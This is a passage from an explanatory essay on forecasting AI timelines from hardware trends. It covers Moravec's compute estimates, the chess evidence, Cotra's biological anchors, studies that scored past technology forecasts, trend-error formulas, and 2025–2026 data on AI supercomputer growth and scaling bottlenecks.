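The freeze shows how a correct hardware forecast can give the wrong date for an AI ability. Suppose someone in 1960 knew that AI needed 1,000 MIPS and correctly predicted that computers would improve 100,000-fold in 30 years. They would have expected AI researchers to have 1,000 MIPS by about 1978. The researchers got it in 2000. The forecast was 22 years too early because it assumed they would keep spending as much on each machine.

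### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, an economist, asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to anyone in the field. If it depends on the typical computer, governments could speed up progress by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec needed data on that machine. Some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a parallel computer from Thinking Machines, before 1990.

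Moravec answered that the Connection Machine had been little help. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop computer. He estimated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would put them about seven years ahead, but thought the political reaction would cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the chosen laboratories would still have ten times as much computing as before.

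Moravec then built a simple model in which each researcher and each workstation costs $100,000 a year, and the price of computing halves every year. In this model, 1,000 researchers would have the hardware for full AI in year 20, while ten researchers, each using a $10 million supercomputer, would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. In saying so he conceded much of Hanson's point, because the date of AI would then depend on the number of experiments as well as the speed of the machines. Hanson added that if large teams were as efficient as small ones, the best plan would be to stop research, wait for cheap hardware and then hire millions of people.

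His other objection was that Moravec had chosen favourable examples. Progress in chess, vision and speech recognition had followed computer speed, but many AI researchers avoided those fields because they knew speed was the constraint there. They worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster machines don't supply by themselves. Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised a great many logical inferences per second and produced little.

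Large language models have since weakened this objection. They acquire much of their knowledge during training, so a faster computer can help them acquire more. But they also required vast amounts of digital text and better network designs, and Moravec's extrapolation includes neither.

### Chess as a test

Chess programs were not affected by the freeze because companies such as IBM, Control Data and Cray gave chess programmers access to their fastest machines. If faster hardware improves ability, the effect should be visible in chess. According to Moravec, the best programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is 1,900 points over 23 doublings in the number of sequences, or about 80 points per doubling.

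On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, an 80-point lead means an expected score of about 61%, so a program that examined twice as many moves would have had only a modest advantage over its predecessor. Moravec attributes part of the gain to better ideas, stored openings and tuned scoring rather than to hardware.

Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, finds that Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially, and it treats this as evidence of diminishing returns. That impression comes partly from the Elo scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in ratings means exponential growth in the odds.

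Extrapolating computers' chess ratings worked well. In 1990 Kurzweil used them to predict that a computer would beat the world champion by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his brain estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no independent way to measure that share. If matching Deep Blue had required ten times as much power, a share of one third might have seemed just as plausible.

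Later chess programs needed much less hardware than Deep Blue. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on a personal computer, examining about 8 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level on a mobile phone, examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Better software had cut the required search 10,000-fold in 12 years, so a human-to-computer conversion based on Deep Blue would have been far too high.

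Faster hardware steadily improved chess programs because programmers already had a method that could use it. Go programs had access to the same hardware, but it helped them little until programmers found better ways to search and to judge positions. In 1998 a strong amateur beat one of the best go programs after giving it a head start of 29 stones. A program first beat a top professional in an even match in 2015 or 2016, depending on who counts as a top professional.

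### Counting the computing used in training

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy compared several ways to estimate the answer. His estimate based on the brain's mechanisms ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations a second. That range spans about 13 doublings, or about 20 years of progress at 18 months per doubling. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

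Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022 nearly reaches 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so hardware at Carlsmith's middle estimate is already on sale for the price of a car. But that estimate covers only the computing needed to run a finished program, and creating one takes far more. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train LLaMA-3.1-405B, which would have taken 12,000 years on a machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second.

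Moravec had foreseen the difference between training a program and running it. In 1998 he suggested that factories might train robot programs on computers 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the trained programs into the robots. Meta similarly trained its model on up to 16,000 chips and could run it on 16. But Moravec based his dates for humanlike machines on the cheap computer inside the robot, not on when someone could afford the training.

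Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, made training the centre of her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She wanted to predict transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution. Her lowest starting point was the computing a brain does while a person grows up:

**10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ operations**

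Her highest estimate, about 10⁴¹ operations, was for all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution. She based several estimates in the middle on how much training a brain-sized neural network might need. She then projected the combined effect of cheaper computing, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets. Including algorithms and budgets addresses much of what went wrong in earlier forecasts, since better software had changed how much computing chess required and AI researchers' budgets had caused the one-MIPS freeze.

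Her median date was around 2050, with about a 15% chance by 2036. In August 2022 she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to about 35%. She made these changes mainly because she had concluded that AI able to automate much of AI research might be enough to transform the economy, and that such a system might be easier to train than she had assumed. New hardware data influenced her less.

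One of Cotra's starting points, the computation in a human upbringing, has already been tested. Google's language model PaLM, published in April 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in training, more than twice that amount, and was not transformative. This is evidence against her lowest estimate, to which she had given little weight, but it does not rule out the others. Her forecast spreads probability over many decades, so it would not be proved wrong even if transformative AI had not arrived by 2040.

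## How accurate are these forecasts when many are scored together?

Long-range forecasts about computing have come true more often than forecasts about most other technologies. Two studies found that about 80% or more of the computing forecasts were right about what would exist by a given year. Studies that also required the date to be roughly right found success rates of at most 40%. When forecasters extrapolate a steady growth rate ten years ahead, their predicted speeds are typically off by a factor of two or three, which is two or three years of progress.

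### Forecasts that something will exist

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge how many had happened. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" down to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay".

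About 45% of the forecasts passed. In computing and communication about 80% did, while in every other field fewer than about 50% did. The panel rated cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the worst.

Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising and its costs falling in 1967. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) argues that someone who extrapolated past progress in 1966 would have overestimated progress in new materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

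The 80% is rough. The 100 forecasts covered nine fields, or about 11 per field on average, so judging two forecasts differently could change a field's score by almost 20 points. Some of the forecasts were also easy, since many businesses already used computers in 1967. Nobody asked other experts at the time what they expected, so we can't tell how much Kahn and Wiener knew that others didn't.

They were too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that many to come true. Only the computing and communication forecasts came close to that rate.

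Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap between fields. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a defence analyst's book and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as a fully tested system, a product on sale or equipment in use. The scientists could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

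| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

The top three categories, which mostly concern information, averaged 0.87, while the other four averaged 0.65. If we count every forecast that was at least half right, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. With a stricter cut-off, it would arise about once in 30 times.

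Part of the gap comes from how Kott and Perconti built the list. The lowest category has only nine forecasts, and at most seven could be right because four of them form two contradictory pairs. The analyst's book predicted that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms, while other sources predicted airborne versions of both.

The scoring rule was also loose about dates, because a technology that appeared in 1998 counted as a correct forecast for 2020. On the other hand, the judges assessed the forecasts about two years before the deadline. Kott and Perconti had also removed the caveats from the original forecasts, so a statement that something might be possible if research went well became a prediction that it would exist.

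### Forecasts with a date

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, also tested dates. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

The forecasts came from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and all looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins could verify 435 of them, of which 152 (35%) were successful. The success rate was 37% for technology and 18% for the economy. For Kahn and Wiener's book, it was 38%, based on 32 forecasts, compared with 45% when Albright's panel judged the book.

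An earlier study from the same company, by Fye and colleagues (2013), applied the same 30% rule to about 300 technology forecasts. Kott and Perconti report that it found a success rate of 38 to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Mullins found no such drop, with success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for those of more than 20 years.

The 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one, which partly explains why longer forecasts did no worse in the later study. Both studies used the rule, so it can't explain why they disagree. Open Philanthropy had chosen its reports partly for their analytical rigour, which may have made the forecasts in them more accurate.

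| Set of forecasts | Number scored | Rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list for 2000 | 100 | Panel's average rating | 45% (computing and communication 80%) |
| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | Exists by the deadline | 76% (information technologies 87%) |
| Fye and colleagues' technology forecasts | About 300 | Date within 30% | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Sixteen reports from 1964 to 2000 | 435 | Date within 30% | 35% (technology 37%) |

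A success rate of 35% means little unless we know how often a guess would succeed. Mullins puts this at 21%. The calculation assumes that guesses are spread evenly from one to 36 years ahead, which makes the window for success about 11 years wide on average. It also assumes that the event could happen at any time in a span of 59 years, and 11 years is roughly a fifth of that. With a span of 36 years, a guess would succeed about 27% of the time. The choice of span is fairly arbitrary, and Muehlhauser did not find this baseline convincing.

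Mullins concludes that every forecasting method beat guessing, but the statistical test doesn't support this because it could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. Expert panels' forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, below the guessing baseline, but the sample is too small to prove that they were worse.

Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends, as one would with computer speeds, succeeded most often, at 48%. But more than a third of them came from a single NASA report, in which 19 of 28 were right. The rest succeeded 37% of the time, about the same as forecasts from computer models. The poor result for experts also comes almost entirely from one 1964 report. The differences between methods may therefore reflect the quality of individual reports more than the methods themselves.

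Mullins also finds that forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. But that analysis could measure the error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts that had come true. Many of the other 187 must have been too early. Among the expert forecasts, 19 events had happened, on average six years earlier than predicted, and 39 had not. Averaging only those 19 makes the experts look more pessimistic than they were.

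### What the tallies leave out

None of these studies counts the important technologies that none of the forecasters predicted, so a forecaster could score 100% by making a few safe predictions and missing everything else. Kott and Perconti consider failing to predict a technology just as serious as predicting one that never comes, because an enemy may surprise a country with a weapon it did not foresee.

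Forecasts also go unscored because nobody can check them. Mullins left 43% of the assessable forecasts unverified, mostly for lack of time or good data. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check decades later. Muehlhauser's example is a 1967 prediction of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. The two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

He also points out that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result if they were made with 50% confidence, but a bad one if they were made with 90%. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check the results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran two better-designed studies, but most of the forecasts in one looked only one to six months ahead, and "long-term" in the other usually meant three to five years.

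Bell and Gray remarked that Bell's hardware forecasts had been too conservative and his software forecasts too optimistic. No tally separates hardware from software, so the tallies can't be used to test this. The remark fits Bell's 1975 price forecast, but hardware forecasts can also be too optimistic. The same chapter repeats the chip industry's expectation that a single memory chip would hold 8 gigabytes in 2010. The largest on sale that year held about half a gigabyte.

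Steady trends may still be a better guide than lists of coming breakthroughs. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's *Technology Review* did poorly at forecasting breakthrough technologies. The paper suggests following components that have improved rapidly for decades, such as chips.

### Hindcasts of many technologies

Researchers can test trend extrapolation more fairly than expert opinion, because they can apply the same rule to every technology and every starting year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using 10 to 39 years of cost data for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each possible starting year, they fitted several laws of progress to the earlier data and predicted the later costs.

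Nagy and colleagues compared several forecasting laws, including a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law did best and Moore's law came close. The two give nearly the same forecast because production usually grows exponentially. A law that combined them fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

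*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts from the two laws are usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with an expected error of more than a factor of five.

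Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They modelled costs as a random walk with drift, in which the setback from a bad year is permanent, whereas costs that follow an ordinary trend line soon return to it. Under their model, a forecaster should therefore start from the latest figure rather than the old trend line.

### The formula for the error

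Let *y* be the natural logarithm of a machine's speed. Steady growth then adds the same amount to *y* every year. In a random walk with drift, each year's change is the long-run growth rate μ plus a random amount:

***y* this year = *y* last year + μ + noise**

The noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ. A forecaster with *m* past yearly changes estimates μ by averaging them, and assumes that *y* will grow at that rate for the next τ years.

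The noise of those τ years adds up, which contributes τσ² to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/*m*. That mistake repeats every year, so it grows τ-fold and its variance grows τ²-fold. Adding the two gives:

**error variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*)**

Suppose σ is 0.2 and we use 20 past changes to forecast ten years ahead. The variance of the error is 0.04 × (10 + 5) = 0.6, and its square root is 0.77. Since *y* is the logarithm of speed, the typical error in speed is a factor of e^0.77, or about 2.2. If *y* grows by 0.35 a year, so that speed doubles every two years, the error equals 0.77 ÷ 0.35, or 2.2 years of progress. About a third of forecasts will miss by more than this.

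Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with over 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, probably because slow years tend to come in runs. In their corrected model, 63% of one year's noise carries over into the next, so a shock of 1 moves *y* by 1.63 in total.

The table applies both versions to the example.

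| Years ahead | Typical error, independent years | Typical error, slow years in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 1.6, or 1.4 years | Factor of 1.9, or 1.9 years |
| 10 | Factor of 2.2, or 2.2 years | Factor of 2.8, or 3.0 years |
| 20 | Factor of 3.5, or 3.6 years | Factor of 5.5, or 4.9 years |
| 30 | Factor of 5.7, or 4.9 years | Factor of 10.5, or 6.7 years |

The forecaster also has to estimate σ, which raises the expected squared error (in units of the estimated σ) by about 12% when there are 20 past changes and doubles it when there are only five. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years, the longest they report in detail. A forecaster should therefore not discard old data without good reason.

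How much σ matters depends on how fast the technology improves. The ten-year forecasts below use 20 past changes, the simple formula, and Farmer and Lafond's estimates for four technologies.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | σ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | Factor of 2.5, or 1.9 years |
| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | Factor of 4.4, or 3.3 years |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | Factor of 3.5, or 2.1 years |
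| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | Factor of 1.8, or 5.8 years |

Price forecasts will be more accurate for solar modules than for memory chips, but forecasts of the year when a given price is reached will be less accurate. Across all 53 technologies, faster improvement went with larger random changes. Farmer and Lafond fitted a line in which σ is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly growth rate of *y*.

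### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that μ never changes. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their figure of 63% may partly reflect these breaks, because they chose it to match the errors they saw, while direct estimates from the separate technologies averaged only about 25%. In forecasts of more than 11 years, they also found some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

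Clock speed shows how far off a forecast can be when a trend breaks. It rose 50-fold in the 1990s. Extrapolating that rate from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 gives a forecast of about 600 gigahertz for 2016, about 170 times the 3.5 gigahertz that processors reached. With σ from the fitted line, ten past changes and the correction for slow runs, the 95% range extends a factor of about 180 above and below the forecast, so the outcome falls just inside it.

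But a range from about 3 to over 100,000 gigahertz is too wide to help anyone planning a computer. The formula also gives equal odds to a speed 170 times above the forecast and one 170 times below it. An engineer who knew that voltages could not keep falling would have known that the actual speed would be below the forecast.

The choice of data probably also makes the errors look smaller. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They used the whole record to decide which to drop, but a forecaster at the start of a series wouldn't have known which technologies would keep improving.

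Of the 53 technologies kept, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of making many chemicals. Both hindcasting studies also used whatever data was available. People tend to keep long records of products that keep selling, and a technology that failed after five years would leave too short a series to include.

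The selection doesn't always favour the forecaster. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 comparison of expert and trend-based forecasts for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. The review also reports a successful forecast, tested over only four years. Zhang and colleagues (2019) fitted Moore's law to processors' transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range.

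### The slow decade as a test

The formula would have predicted the slow growth of supercomputer speed between 1978 and 1988 from 1978, but not from 1976. The hindcast from 1976 gave about 8,500 megaflops for 1988, compared with the Cray Y-MP's 2,667. In 1978 the Cray-1 still held the record, so the same gain since 1964 had taken 14 years instead of 12, and the estimated growth rate fell from 39% to 33% a year. At that lower rate, the forecast for 1988 is about 2,700 megaflops, almost exactly right.

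The table compares four cases, including a single Y-MP processor and a hypothetical decade in which speed did not rise. Its σ values come from the fitted line and are 0.27 for the 1976 forecasts and 0.24 for the 1978 forecasts. The calculations also allow for several slow years in a row.

| Forecast for 1988 | Predicted megaflops | Outcome | Too high by a factor of | Typical error factor | Chance of a shortfall this large |
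|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine, from 1976 | 8,500 | 2,667 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 26% |
| Fastest machine, from 1978 | 2,700 | 2,667 | 1.03 | 3.7 | 49% |
| One processor, from 1976 | 8,500 | 333 | 26 | 5.9 | 3% |
| Fastest machine, from 1978, if speed had stayed flat | 2,700 | 160 | 17 | 3.7 | 1.5% |

The slowdown in the fastest machines was well within the normal error of a 12-year forecast. The slowdown in single processors was unusual, but among 53 technologies we would expect one or two to fall that far short of their forecasts. Ten years without any progress would have been even rarer, and would have been good evidence that the old trend had broken.

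These chances depend on a σ estimated from the costs of other technologies, because three supercomputers are too few to give a reliable estimate. If the CDC 7600's peak was 36 megaflops, the estimate from the 1964 to 1976 machines is about 0.5, and even a decade without any increase in speed would not be unusual. If its peak was 15 megaflops, the estimate is 0.03, and almost any change in the rate of growth would look like a break from the trend.

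The result for the real machines is less sensitive to the value of σ. The Y-MP would fall outside the 95% range of the 1976 forecast only if σ were below about 0.09, and the lowest value for any of the four electronic technologies is 0.24.

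## How can one judge whether a hardware-based timeline will hold?

Nobody can be sure in advance, but many earlier timelines failed for reasons that someone could have looked into at the time. The record suggests six questions to ask about a new one:

1. Which measure is the forecaster extrapolating? Clock speed, peak speed and Linpack speed have all grown at different rates.
2. What has been driving the growth? Until 2013, supercomputer builders hid slower progress in chips by using more power.
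3. How long can each driver keep growing? Clock speeds stalled once voltages could fall no further.
4. Who will have the machines? AI researchers stayed at about one MIPS for thirty years while computers in general improved 100,000-fold.
5. How uncertain is the amount of computing the task needs? Better methods did far more than faster hardware to break RSA-129.
6. Could somebody decide to stop? Nobody paid for the giant machine in Moravec's first forecast.

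Forecasts of AI computing are a good test case for these questions because AI computing is growing very fast and the first results are already available.

### The trend in AI supercomputers

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To be included, a system had to use AI chips, stand on a single campus and reach at least 1% of the speed of the fastest system at the time. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up, then extrapolated from xAI's Colossus, the fastest system in March 2025.

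| | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Projected leader, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (16-bit operations per second) | ×2.5 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²² |
| Number of chips | ×1.6 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Power, including cooling | ×2.0 | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | ×1.9 | $7 billion | $200 billion |

Speed per chip also rose 1.6-fold a year, even though clock speeds had stalled long before. The data set covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing, and many of the power and cost figures are estimates.

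These are peak speeds. Pilz and colleagues assume that a training run reaches about 40% of the peak, so a forecaster who treats peak speed as actual speed will be a year too early at the current growth rate. Measured growth also depends on the number format. The fastest company-owned machines improved 2.7-fold a year at 16 bits, but 3.0-fold in whichever format runs fastest, because newer chips can also calculate with 8-bit numbers. Each move to shorter numbers gives a one-time gain, and developers already run some finished models with 4-bit numbers, so there can't be many such gains left.

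The choice of machines makes a larger difference. The growth rate of 2.5 comes from the top ten, but the record rose only 57-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, between January 2019, when Oak Ridge's Summit held it, and March 2025. The top ten grew faster because Summit and a few other early machines were far ahead of the rest, which then caught up. At 1.9-fold a year, the speed projected for mid-2030 would arrive in early 2032. A forecaster in June 2024 would have projected even slower growth, since the record had risen only sevenfold in five years, but Colossus raised it eightfold in the next nine months.

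### Mostly money and power

Speed is the product of money spent and speed per dollar. If speed grew 2.5-fold a year and cost grew 1.9-fold, speed per dollar grew about 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth. Higher power use accounts for a similar share, since speed per watt rose 1.34-fold a year.

Traditional supercomputers depended much less on rising budgets than AI supercomputers have. By The Next Platform's figures, a Cray-1 cost $37 million in 2023 dollars. El Capitan, almost half a century later, cost about $600 million. The price of a leading machine therefore rose by about 6% a year, compared with 90% a year for leading AI supercomputers.

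A trend like this can slow down a lot even if chip design runs into no problems. If spending on the leading machine stopped rising, its speed would double about every two and a half years instead of every nine months. If that happened in mid-2028, the machine projected for 2030 would arrive in early 2035.

### A first test

Doubling every year from 300 MW in March 2025 gives about 850 MW by September 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the successor to Colossus, in Memphis, at 946 MW. The two figures are close, but the comparison needs two corrections.

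Colossus 2 reached 946 MW by mid-June, when the trend stood at about 720 MW. The 946 MW excludes cooling, which Pilz and colleagues include. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), total power at sites like this one is usually about 1.4 times as much, which gives about 1,320 MW for Colossus 2. That is about 1.8 times what the trend implied, so Colossus 2 was roughly ten months early.

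It also had about 440,000 chips, compared with the trend's projection of 300,000 for that month, and cost $35.8 billion, compared with $14 billion. Epoch's cost figure may include the buildings, which Pilz and colleagues leave out of theirs. They put buildings at about $10 billion per gigawatt, which would explain only a little more than half of the cost gap.

One data point like this can show that growth didn't stop in 2025, but it is weak evidence of the growth rate. Measured in June 2026, the step from Colossus to Colossus 2 implies that power grew 3.2-fold a year. Measured in November, the same step implies 2.4-fold, because nothing much larger had opened in the meantime. (Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had passed Colossus 2 in power for computing, with 1,037 MW, but probably draws less in total because its cooling needs less power.) Epoch expects only about 80% of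 its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. By the error formula for trends, a miss by a factor of two would be normal even over 15 months.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year, based on ten successive records since August 2024, several of them set by the same sites. When the analysts varied the data within its likely errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. They expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several big projects should bring the record back to the trend. The pause may be shorter, because Epoch's page on Colossus 2 shows that site growing by about 60% in early 2027. Either way, a flat year in such a record is weak evidence that the trend has ended.

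Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that in 2026 the Colossus 2 data center would have the computing capacity of 1.4 million H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022. It had 1.1 million in June, and Epoch doesn't expect the next expansion until February 2027. If no expansion comes sooner, the forecast will have been about 26% too high, a gap equal to two to three months of growth at the recent pace.

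### The case that growth can continue to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, asks how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. Training runs had been growing fourfold a year, which would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, some 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-4 needed. The report estimates the largest run that each possible bottleneck would allow:

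| Bottleneck | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is likely to be possible, and that power will run short first. But Epoch's low estimate for every bottleneck except the last is below the trend. If the power available at one campus matched the low estimate, the largest run would be one-twentieth of the trend value. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is a delay of about two years.

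The power estimate starts from Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, which trained on a cluster that needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as LLaMA's, or 6 GW.

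Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, which can't continue forever. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest runs had been getting 1.4 times as long each year, and would last 16 months by 2030 if this continued. Developers don't want to wait that long, because better methods would appear before they finished. If runs stop getting longer, the hardware's computing power has to grow faster to keep training compute on the same trend.

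### Power, chips and money in 2026

The projection of 9 GW at one site is the weakest part of the forecast. Epoch expected a single campus to have between 2 and 5 GW by 2030. On its November 2026 list, the largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW for computing expected in 2028. With cooling, that comes to about 2.7 GW, close to the trend for that year. Reaching 9 GW by 2030 would then take a threefold increase in two years. The list covers only sites where construction has started, so it may not yet include the largest site of 2030, but the most recent American power stations of over 3 GW took about five years to build.

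Developers are trying to get around this by generating their own power. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest projects proposed in 2025 are off-grid campuses of several gigawatts. At Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, and the site went from cleared land to 946 MW in about 16 months. But a proposal does not guarantee that a project will be built, as the history of promised supercomputers shows.

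Companies can also spread a training run over several sites. Google reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Epoch thought a company could assemble between 2 and 45 GW this way by 2030. If multi-site training becomes common, the size of the largest single machine will no longer indicate how much computing a company can use. The 9 GW forecast could then prove wrong even if AI training stays on trend.

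Reaching two million chips looks much easier, because the number would have to grow by 46% a year from the 440,000 in Colossus 2, and the past trend was faster. Pilz and colleagues estimate that manufacturers will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so the leading machine would take between 1% and 27% of a year's output. The range is wide because it depends on factories that don't exist yet. According to a March 2026 headline on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the bottlenecks of the previous year were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Processor manufacturing was not the limit, so a forecaster who looked only at processor factories would have overestimated the supply.

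A $200 billion machine would also need about $90 billion worth of buildings. If Epoch's cost for Colossus 2 includes buildings, the cost of the leading site would have to rise by about 70% a year from mid-2026 to reach that total. Epoch reported in another headline, from February 2026, that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a rise of about 65% a year. So the projection requires the investment boom to continue at nearly the same pace for another four years. Pilz and colleagues consider this feasible if AI earns enough to justify the spending, but a hardware trend can't show whether it will.

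### The case that it will slow

In February 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He means that scaling will bring slower gains in ability, not that hardware will run short, so he and Epoch could both be right.

Ord's argument concerns how developers divide their computing between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it practises tasks and receives rewards for correct answers. Reinforcement learning used to take only a small part of the computing, so developers could increase it very quickly without adding much to the total. Ord estimated that they could still multiply it by ten before it matched pre-training, and then by ten again, since GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a run of that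 size. After that, any further increase would need a larger total budget.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could increase this later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the two steps would take only eight months. Epoch likewise doubted that such growth could last much more than a year, but expected the total computing used for training to return to its old trend afterwards.

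Ord also thinks that more computing yields surprisingly little improvement. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing. If computing grows fourfold a year, each halving takes ten years. How serious this is depends on how much more useful a small reduction in error makes a model, and nobody has a good way to work that out. Past models became much more useful while their error fell slowly.

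### Who has the machines

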